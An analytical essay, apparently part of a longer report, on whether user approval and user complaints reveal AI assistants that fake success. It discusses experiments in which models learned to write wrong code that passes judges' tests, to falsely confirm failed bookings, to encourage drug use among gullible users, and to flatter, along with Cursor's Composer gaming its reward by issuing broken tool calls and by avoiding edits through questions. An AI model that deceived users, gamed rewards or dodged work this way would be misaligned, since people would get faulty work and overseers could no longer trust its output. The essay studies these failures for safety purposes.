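The experiments do not show that programmers are better than doctors at spotting errors, and the tasks are too different to rank the professions. Programmers accepted about half of the wrong assertions. The dermatology physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 35% of the cases where that could happen, and even very experienced radiologists went wrong more than half the time. In both fields, experts miss a large share of planted errors and the more skilled miss fewer, so it is unlikely that programmers noticed faked success in 2025 just because they were unusually good judges.

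| | Programming | Law | Medicine | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Running the code is part of the work, reading it is slow | Minutes to find a case, longer to read it | Sometimes as much work as making the diagnosis | Fair in medicine, mixed in law |
| Speed of consequence | Seconds for a crash, perhaps never for a silent defect | Weeks or months, if an opponent or judge notices | Days to years | The delays are clear, but their effect on checking is conjecture |
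| Where a correction goes | Into the session log | Into a court's order | Into the patient's record | Clear for law, largely conjecture for medicine |

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that clinicians defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. The doctor in Du, Paluch and colleagues' 2024 study, *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, said that checking GPT-4's answers took more effort than making the diagnosis without it. This is one doctor's view of an old model, but the extra effort would explain why a busy clinician might skip the check.

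Invented citations are the main evidence that effort doesn't fully explain whether people check their assistants' work, because looking up a case is easy and some lawyers still don't do it. The lawyers in the database may be a careless minority, and most lawyers may check every case. Another possible explanation is that checks need to happen automatically. A programmer's tools run the code whether or not she is suspicious, whereas a lawyer has to doubt a citation enough to look it up. No study has compared the two directly. Courts could test the idea by running every filing through a citation checker on arrival and seeing how quickly invented cases disappeared.

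The effect of faster feedback is harder to establish. In the gym tasks, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. A lawyer who has to explain an invented case to a judge presumably learns at least as much, but only after filing the brief, and a doctor may never hear what became of a patient. It is reasonable to guess that faster results would make lawyers and doctors check more carefully, but nobody has tested this across professions.

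A programmer's corrections to her agent end up in the session log. Courts describe a lawyer's mistake in far more detail than any user report does, but in 466 of the 587 US entries the tool is either "Implied" or "Unidentified". In one appeal the lawyer named two research products among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors. The developer may never learn that its product was at fault. A doctor who disagrees with a suggested diagnosis can write the right one in the patient's notes without telling the assistant, and the conversation then looks the same as one in which she took its advice.

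## What happens when user approval is used to train the assistant?

A programmer's rejection of an edit often reaches the company that made the agent, whereas a doctor's disagreement with an assistant may never leave the patient's notes. The company can investigate the rejection as a complaint. It can also use the rejection, along with millions of other responses, to train the next version. Training on approval makes an assistant more likely to do whatever earned approval, including things that users approved by mistake.

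### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company uses reinforcement learning on ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, some for whether an answer is correct or safe and others for whether users like it. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model's behavior depends on which signals the company uses and how much weight each one gets.

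The simplest signal from users is a rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The user has seen only one answer, so the rating doesn't compare it with another. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a training method designed to learn from such ratings.

Users can also choose between answers, as on the public website Chatbot Arena, where a person types a question and picks the better of two models' replies. A developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict such choices, and then use it to score far more answers than people could read. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people preferred long or confident answers, the reward model will probably give such answers higher scores too.

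The company that makes a coding tool can record which edits users keep. Cursor's Tab feature guesses a programmer's next change as she types, and she accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward. Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which equals *p* − 0.25, so the model scores higher by showing nothing when *p* is below 25%.

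The model that Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers typed as much as before, they accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. Nearly all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that they would have rejected, which the reward encouraged. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was correct.

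Pressing a key is also a very quick judgement. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. Its plug-in logs a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if she makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so a programmer who is still reading after 10 seconds counts as rejecting it. The programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested took far longer than 10 seconds to judge a single assertion, and still approved many wrong ones.

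### A simple model of when faking pays

The model in this subsection is an illustration. Its detection rates come from an experiment, but most of the other numbers are invented.

Suppose an agent cannot do a task. It can present a faked success or report honestly that it failed. The user detects a fake with chance *d* and approves an honest report of failure with chance *a*. Approval scores 1, an honest report that the user doesn't approve scores 0, and a detected fake costs *c*. On average, faking scores (1 − *d*) − *cd*, which equals 1 − *d*(1 + *c*), and honesty scores *a*. Training discourages faking only if honesty scores more, which happens when

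*d* > (1 − *a*) / (1 + *c*).

People seldom reward an assistant for failing, so let *a* be 0.3. If the penalty for a detected fake equals the reward for an approval (*c* = 1), users must detect more than 35% of fakes. Of the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested, only the advanced group exceeded this threshold, fixing 57% of silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. If a detected fake gets no reward or penalty (*c* = 0), the threshold rises to 70%, which neither group reached.

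These rates come from small groups and measure repairs rather than detections, so the advanced programmers' true detection rate could plausibly be above or below 35%.

Under the formula, a developer can seemingly make up for weak users by raising the penalty or by rewarding honest reports of failure more generously. Both can backfire because users also reject good work. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers rejected 26% of the correct assertions. The last column of the table shows an agent's score for a task it really finished, if users reject sound work at that rate and the developer treats every rejection as a detected fake.

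| Chance of approving an honest failure report (*a*) | Cost of a detected fake (*c*) | Detection needed | Programmers who reach it | Score for finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | None | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 35% | Advanced, and intermediate narrowly | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 14% | All three groups | −0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% | Advanced and intermediate | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10% | All three groups | 0.48 |

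An honest report of failure scores *a*, so in the last three rows the agent scores higher by reporting failure even when it has finished the task. Only the second row discourages faking and still rewards finished work, and only for the more skilled programmers.

No choice of *a* and *c* avoids this if users reject sound work at least as often as they reject fakes. If *f* is the chance that a user rejects sound work, *a* has to lie above 1 − *d*(1 + *c*) and below 1 − *f*(1 + *c*), which is possible only if *d* is larger than *f*. The beginners' 17% is below the 26%, but the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different people doing different tasks.

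The penalty also works as intended only if the developer can tell a detected fake from an honest failure that disappointed the user, and a thumbs-down doesn't distinguish them. If every thumbs-down subtracts *c*, whatever the reason, an honest report scores *a* − *c*(1 − *a*) on average, and the condition for discouraging faking becomes *d* > 1 − *a*. The size of the penalty no longer affects the threshold, which is 70% when *a* = 0.3. A programmer who writes "this returns fixed values for the two test years" supplies the missing information, provided that a person or a program reads the message before it becomes a score.

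The model leaves out users who give no verdict and users who approve a fake but discover it later. It also leaves out the tests, paid reviewers and automatic monitors that developers use alongside approval, which catch some fakes that users miss. Finally, it treats *d* as fixed and the same for every user, though experiments from 2024 suggest that both assumptions can fail.

### Programs that pass the evaluator's own tests

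Training on human approval can make incorrect code harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on programming problems with human judges. They used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model, and a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem.

In a pilot, people checked each program by writing about 2.4 simple tests. The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded the assistant whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

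Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence.

The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems the assistant got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. In the threshold model, detection fell from about 70% to about 52%. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the drop.

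Before training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students who couldn't follow the code relied on tests instead. In one pair of programs for the same problem, the student's tests caught errors in the earlier model's version but not in the trained model's, even though the trained model's version passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier version passed 58.3%.

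The reward depended on simple tests, and the model got better at passing them. This result doesn't require an intention to deceive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers became more correct and misled people far less often, which suggests that the weak reward caused the problem.

The paper also reports a larger effect on reading comprehension, where a model had to pick the right answer to a question about a long story and argue for it, but later work casts doubt on that result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

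Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model and gave both it and the reward model each story in full. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original finding. When they again cut the newer model's stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy was barely better than guessing. They repeated only one of the two reading experiments, and without human judges.

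The critics ran their two experiments to correct the paper, but the runs also compare a judge who can inspect the evidence with one who cannot. Training on the reward model's approval improved the model's answers when the story was available, but taught it almost nothing useful when the story was missing. Because the critics restored the story for both the model and the reward model, we can't credit all of the improvement to the better-informed judge.

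*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that the critics posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that other companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with limited time can't check a long document either. That is a reasonable description of many lay users, but the original paper presented the setup as ordinary training practice and didn't mention these limits.

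The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, or word pieces, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. The critics still wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Nobody seems to have rerun the experiment with these faults fixed. Nine of the ten students got worse at judging programs, but with so few participants the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The finding is plausible because the reward imitated how programmers check code, but it comes from one small study of a model that is now very old.

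### Failures that the user cannot see

Lay users often see only the assistant's messages, as when someone books a flight through it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models that played customers and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. When it mentioned the error, the simulated customer tended to give a thumbs-down.

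In the threshold model, *a* is low here and *d* is zero at the moment of rating, so faking is the better strategy whatever the penalty. Within a few rounds of training with KTO, the assistant learned to tell customers that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the customer really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or asked for more details as though no error had occurred.

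Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising as harmful. A real customer would discover a missing ticket by the time they reached the airport, but one who had been talked out of the trip might never know that the tool had failed.

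In one experiment, an assistant was trained on user approval in simulated therapy conversations. Some of the simulated users were gullible and gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while treating the rest appropriately. Its scores on standard benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, did not change after this training.

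This kind of targeting would undermine the protection that expert programmers seem to give other users. Suppose half of an agent's users are advanced programmers who detect 57% of fakes, and the other half are beginners who detect 17%. The average is 37%, just above the 35% threshold, so an agent that treats all users alike learns not to fake. An agent that can tell the groups apart does better by being honest with the advanced programmers and faking with the beginners. The advanced programmers then have no faking to report, and a developer who relies on their approval will misjudge how the beginners fare.

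An agent could probably tell which group a user belongs to from what they type. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a model rated users' knowledge of their tasks from the transcripts alone. Nobody seems to have reported a coding agent that fakes success for some users but not others, though this would be hard to find without comparing how the agent treats different users. Williams and colleagues point out that paid reviewers are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its work.

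This evidence is limited because the researchers used simulated feedback instead of real users, and wrote it so that a model could exploit it. They admit that some of it is unrealistic. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results show that ordinary training on approval can produce these behaviours when some users reward them, but not how often real users reward them.

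In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal. It began withdrawing the update three days after the full release because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. OpenAI thinks that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Small-scale tests had not exposed the problem because the users who tried the update liked it.

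*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies recorded where sycophancy appears without identifying its cause, and it explains how training on people's preferences can amplify it. This fits the threshold model, in which an assistant gains from agreeing with a mistaken user whenever the user can't tell that the agreement is unearned. In the GPT-4o case, more lay ratings wouldn't necessarily have helped. More ratings reduce random noise, but if most people prefer the flattering answer, a larger sample only measures that preference more precisely.

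### Training on programmers at Cursor

The best public test of approval from expert users comes from Cursor, whose users are presumably mostly programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs test suites to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases the new version. A full cycle takes about five hours.

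Cursor trains on real users because it finds them much harder to simulate than computers. That seems right, since simulated patients were poor predictors of how real ones behaved in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. But training on real users also means that programmers who carry on with their work are, in effect, grading the next version several times a day.

The published gains are small. Cursor compared versions on live traffic and found that the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both figures would improve if Composer made fewer mistakes, but also if its mistakes became harder to notice, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Scores on the test suites could help separate these explanations, but Jackson and colleagues don't report them.

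Cursor describes two ways in which Composer gamed its reward. One involved tool calls, which the agent must issue in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, and the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring broken calls as bad examples.

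In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Editing rates dropped steeply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Composer's behavior resembled that of the agent in the table that does better by reporting failure than by finishing the work. It may also have looked conscientious to individual users, since one sensible question gives a programmer no reason to suspect that the agent is avoiding work, and the pattern shows up only across many sessions.

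In both cases, Composer exploited the way Cursor turned responses into scores and did not fool programmers about whether its code was right. This is mildly encouraging for the use of expert users' approval, because the programmers' judgement was not the weak point in the cases that came to light. But Cursor could find these cases because they made something it was measuring obviously worse. If Composer faked a solution and programmers accepted it, the share of surviving edits would rise, and Cursor would probably see that as progress.

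Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes gaming the reward a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to get something done will object, so each attempt to game the reward works like a bug report. As they acknowledge, the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. It also covers only the cheating that users notice.

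The main alternative is to score the agent with automatic tests, and Cursor has had trouble with that too. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training must rebuild it and pass the program's own tests. Cursor reports that training on so many artificial tasks led to unexpected reward hacking as the model became more capable.

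Tests and programmers can compensate for each other only where they miss different faults. Tests apply the same standard every time but check only what somebody thought to write down, while a programmer can notice that a feature is useless even though it passes. A silent defect has by definition passed the tests, so the programmer is the last check, and the experiments show that she often misses it. If the developer rewards both passing tests and user approval, the fake solutions that remain after training are likely to be the ones that pass the tests and win the user's approval.

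The balance may shift as agents take on longer jobs. At the time of the March post, Cursor usually got a user's response within an hour of an edit. It expects agents to work in the background, with people returning every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That should make it easier to catch faults that show when somebody uses the finished program, but harder to catch others, because a programmer who returns to several hours of work has much more code to read and gives one verdict on all of it. Even when she is right to reject the work, the assistant's developer has to find out which of the agent's many steps caused the low score.

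## What can user reports tell a developer about safety?

Besides training on users' responses, a developer can use them as a safety signal. The developer learns about a faked success this way only if the user notices it and reports it, and somebody at the company works out the cause.

### How much silence is worth

Suppose an agent fakes 100 results, each for a different user. Let *d* be the chance that a user notices and *r* the chance that a user who notices reports it. The developer can expect 100*dr* reports, and the chance of receiving none is (1 − *dr*)^100.

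If the reporting rate *r* is one in ten, users who notice 40% of the fakes send 4 reports on average, and there is a 2% chance that nobody reports any. Users who notice 5% send 0.5 reports on average, and the chance that nobody reports any rises to 61%. The 40% is close to the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in the gym tasks, but the 5% and the reporting rate are invented.

Suppose the developer initially thinks it equally likely that the agent faked 100 results and that it faked none. The last column of the table shows how likely the developer should think the fakes are after receiving no reports. The rows for single faults use the repair rates from the gym tasks as a rough stand-in for how often users notice the faults.

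| Who receives the 100 fakes | Share noticed | Expected reports | Chance of silence | Chance of fakes, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, fault like the ignored refunds | 75% | 7.5 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Programmers, average silent defect | 40% | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| Programmers, fault like the merged class times | 8% | 0.8 | 43% | 30% |
| Lay users | 5% | 0.5 | 61% | 38% |

If people who notice 40% of fakes report none, a developer can almost rule fakes out, whereas a lack of reports from the lay users only lowers the developer's estimate from 50% to 38%. A lack of reports is therefore strong evidence only when users can judge the work. Programmers can't always do so, and when they miss a type of fault as often as they missed the merged class times, their silence is nearly as uninformative as the lay users'.

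Millions of users may eventually report a common fault even if they are poor judges, but a large developer could miss those reports among its usual complaints. In this example, silence from lay users would be as informative after about 800 fakes as silence from programmers after about 100, but a large company always receives some complaints. Suppose it normally receives 1,000 a week, give or take 100. If the agent fakes 10,000 results in a week, users who notice 40% add 400 complaints, which stands out, while users who notice 5% add 50, which is within the normal variation.

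If a company records pushback automatically and reads the log, so that every fault a user notices reaches the company, *r* rises to 1. Even users who notice only 5% of fakes then produce 5 reports, and the chance that the company receives none falls below 1%. In this model, a company with lay users gains more by collecting everything they notice than by finding users eight times as observant.

The company still has to find the cause. If it can trace one report in four, the 4 reports from good judges yield one traced fault on average, with a 37% chance of tracing none. These figures are too pessimistic for common faults, since the tenth similar report is easier to trace than the first. Still, in two episodes when programmers complained that Claude had got worse, tracing the cause took up most of the time.

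### Three server faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had gotten worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

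From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A user who reached the wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up messages, so a few people were badly affected while most noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

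Another fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely words likely. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The third fault sometimes excluded the most probable next word. It depended on factors such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

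Anyone can spot a Thai greeting in an English answer, but it takes more skill to notice that a model's code is slightly worse than it was last week. For the misrouted requests, the only symptom Anthropic describes is degraded responses.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not sent in as feedback. Such rules make automatic logging less useful than it was in the model. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change.

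On 9 September, Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted the company's notice confirming two faults, one of which had lasted from 5 August to 4 September. Three days later, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added that one of the faults had also affected the older model Opus 3. User reports had pointed the engineers to this problem. Anthropic gave a full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

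Some users had accused Anthropic of deliberately serving worse answers to save money. The company denied this. If its account is right, the users' reports were good evidence that quality had fallen, but the users were wrong about the cause, which they had no way to see.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026 users began complaining again, this time mostly about Claude Code. They told Nolan (2026) that it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work (*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

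Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which had not itself changed.

| Change | In effect | Result | Why Anthropic's checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude thought less before acting | Tests showed only slightly worse results, with much shorter waits |
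| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made its edits | Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, hid the bug from staff |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between actions | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Weeks of tests showed no drop, but a broader set later showed one of 3% |

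The bug in the second row got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Once the company started looking for the cause, it took more than a week to find and confirm it. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

The first change was a response to user feedback. Some users had complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic reduced the thinking. Anyone can notice a long wait, but users see the benefit of careful thinking only if they can judge the quality of the work. Anthropic redesigned the thinking setting several times to make it more noticeable, but most people left it on medium. It reversed the change after more users said they preferred better results. If Claude Code's users had been unable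 to judge code, Anthropic might have received only the complaints about waiting.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. TechRadar reports that she drew on more than 6,800 coding sessions, nearly 235,000 tool calls and nearly 18,000 blocks of reasoning. She found that Claude had gone from reading several files before changing anything to editing straight away. Her team also had an automatic check for Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission. The violations it caught rose from none in early March to around ten a day. She wrote that every senior engineer on her team had noticed something similar.

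Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo was probably misreading some of the data. He said Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning but had not reduced it. Nine days after Nolan's article about the backlash, Anthropic published its explanation, which confirmed that a bug had been discarding reasoning. This partly vindicated Laurenzo, but she dated the change in Claude's behaviour from late February, before any of the three faults. Something else may have contributed, perhaps the "adaptive thinking" that Anthropic had introduced in early February, which lets the model decide how much to reason. A lay user could hardly have produced an analysis like hers, but even an expert with thousands of logs can struggle to identify a cause from outside the company.

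According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), many users first assumed that the problem was their own. An engineer said on X that the experience makes you "start questioning the quality of your own work" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, 2026). If professional programmers doubted themselves, someone who has never programmed is probably even less likely to blame the tool, and so to report a fault.

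Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because people used its feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Even so, seven weeks passed between the first change and the full explanation.

In both episodes, programmers who used Claude every day noticed that it had become worse than they were used to. Users cannot detect a fault this way if it has been there from the beginning. Nolan cites tests by Veracode, a security company, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The rate was 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, both older models, and around 30% for OpenAI's models. Someone who had switched from an older Claude model to Opus 4.7 would have seen almost no difference in this respect.

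Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. He warned that novice developers would not catch the flaws. Nolan reports Kennedy's figure second-hand and without a method, so it is weak evidence of the size of the decline, but the warning about novices is consistent with the experiments on programmers.

### Does gradual release bring faults to light?

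The spring episode can support opposite views of how safe it is to release AI systems and learn from what happens. Users found faults that extensive testing had missed, and the company fixed them. But confirming the faults took weeks, even though they were ordinary bugs that made the product visibly worse for paying customers.

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing increasingly capable systems one after another iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, says the company once imagined artificial general intelligence arriving in a single leap. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. People get time to adapt, and they provide "valuable feedback" on the risks and benefits. In an earlier statement, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition also gives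 governments time to put regulation in place.

The best evidence for this view is that real use keeps revealing problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI wrote that in its first two years of offering language models to outside developers, it learned things about misuse that it could not have learned otherwise. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model OpenAI had trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on what it had seen, then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

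The users in that example worked at a company that builds such models, and the company could pause access and examine what had happened. The example is therefore good evidence for gradual release among people who can judge the system, starting with very few of them, but weaker evidence that releasing a system to hundreds of millions of people will reveal its faults.

OpenAI says that it also tests models before release, that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and that it may restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or secure settings. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research, argued that the post rewrites the company's history and biases it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A company that followed that rule would treat users' silence as permission to continue, but users who can't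 judge a model's safety are likely to stay silent even when it is dangerous.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the opposing argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He observes that in most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If this works for AI, he argues, companies will do it anyway and things will probably turn out well. He therefore urges researchers to concentrate on cases where this method fails because nobody sees what went wrong.

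This can happen when people hide the problem without meaning to. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the customers' experience stays the same or gets worse. He thinks that training a model on human approval similarly corrects the mistakes people notice and favours the ones they overlook, even when the model is not very capable. The experiment in which a model learned to write wrong programs that passed the students' simple tests fits this prediction.

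Another is not knowing what to look for. Suppose a future model designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised, and nobody thinks to ask whether the design would also make a bomb. Customers won't find out by using the generator, however many of them are satisfied. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run better at once but harmed people in ways that took decades to appear.

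He applies the point to expertise too. People who know little about software engineering can't tell good engineers from bad ones, and asking an expert doesn't solve this if they can't tell who is an expert. When he raised this before, a commenter asked whether you could just test if the code works. The gym tasks and the Moltbook exposure suggest that testing helps a good deal but leaves serious faults undetected.

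A commenter on the essay objected that it treats iteration as either working or failing. The commenter argued that training on approval fixes some problems and hides others, so it could make a slightly too dangerous system just safe enough. Wentworth replied that companies have an incentive to fix the problems customers see in AI products, so those problems will disappear without help from safety researchers. In his view, working on them makes no difference to whether people survive.

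Expert users matter to this dispute because they notice problems that other users miss. Wentworth's reply assumes that customers notice the easy problems. Programmers do notice many faults in code, but a patient who receives advice of the same quality may notice none. Iteration will therefore work better for some products than for others, and the record of coding assistants overstates how well it will work elsewhere. That record also bears on the commenter's objection. If training on programmers' approval removes the faults they can see, lay users benefit too, but if it teaches the model to hide faults from programmers, lay users lose the people who might have warned them.

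Neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to Claude Code. OpenAI's view depends on dangerous faults first appearing in small versions that somebody recognises. Wentworth worries about faults that don't, which would be missing from any list of complaints. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to him, asks whether careful steps could lead from a model that accepts correction in familiar situations to one that accepts it everywhere. Its author hopes to find a way but still thinks trying to build a superintelligence like this would be reckless.

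### Panels of professionals

If users can't judge a model's answers, its developer can pay experts to judge them. HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, is the best-known attempt in medicine. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model must answer. A group of 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote 48,562 marking criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a reply can lose points for harmful advice. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points the reply earned divided by the most it could have earned.

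For the parent of the three-month-old with a cough, a physician might award a reply 10 points for naming signs of difficulty breathing, 7 for saying when to see a doctor and 3 for explaining that most coughs pass. These criteria are invented to illustrate the method. A reply that only reassures the parent earns 3 of 20 points, or 15%. Omissions lower the score because the physician has decided in advance what a good answer contains.

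The panel is much more likely than lay users to notice a fault and is certain to report any it notices, but it can find faults only in the conversations it has. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, the chance that the answer appears in none of the panel's 5,000 conversations is 61%, the same as the chance that the lay users above report nothing.

HealthBench also can't show what happens between a patient and an assistant. Models and testers wrote the conversations, which may include details that real patients would leave out. The benchmark scores one reply and doesn't measure what the patient does next. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, this kind of scoring would have captured the chatbots' success on the full scenarios but not how badly people did when using them. HealthBench would also have missed a fault like the misrouted requests unless OpenAI kept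 running it on the live product. Its scores depend, too, on a model correctly judging whether a reply meets the physicians' criteria.

Combining panels with data from users therefore helps most where users' own reports are poorest. A panel can decide what a good answer to a frightened parent looks like, and records of real conversations can show which questions parents ask and what they leave out.

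### AI reviewers

Paying physicians or programmers to read millions of answers is impractical, so the obvious next step is to have a model review them. Yang and colleagues built a checker for false reports that did well at comparing an agent's claims with its log. Judging whether the work itself is correct seems much harder.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models to do this. The code came from a larger experiment in which agents received 20 requests in a row on the same project, each building on the code the agent had left. The experiment used 280 such chains from 140 open-source Python projects, and the agents never saw the tests that determined whether each request had succeeded. On average, the project passed all its hidden tests after only 51% of attempts. Requests failed about twice as often when they built on code with an undetected mistake,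 but code that had passed its tests was nearly as good a foundation as code written by people.

For the review, the researchers took 109 wrong pieces of finished work from each of the ten models and paired each piece with a correct one by the same model on the same request. A reviewer saw one version at a time without knowing which model had written it. The reviewer could write and run its own tests, and then had to accept the work, reject it or abstain. The table shows four of the ten reviewers.

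| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs in which it judged both versions rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

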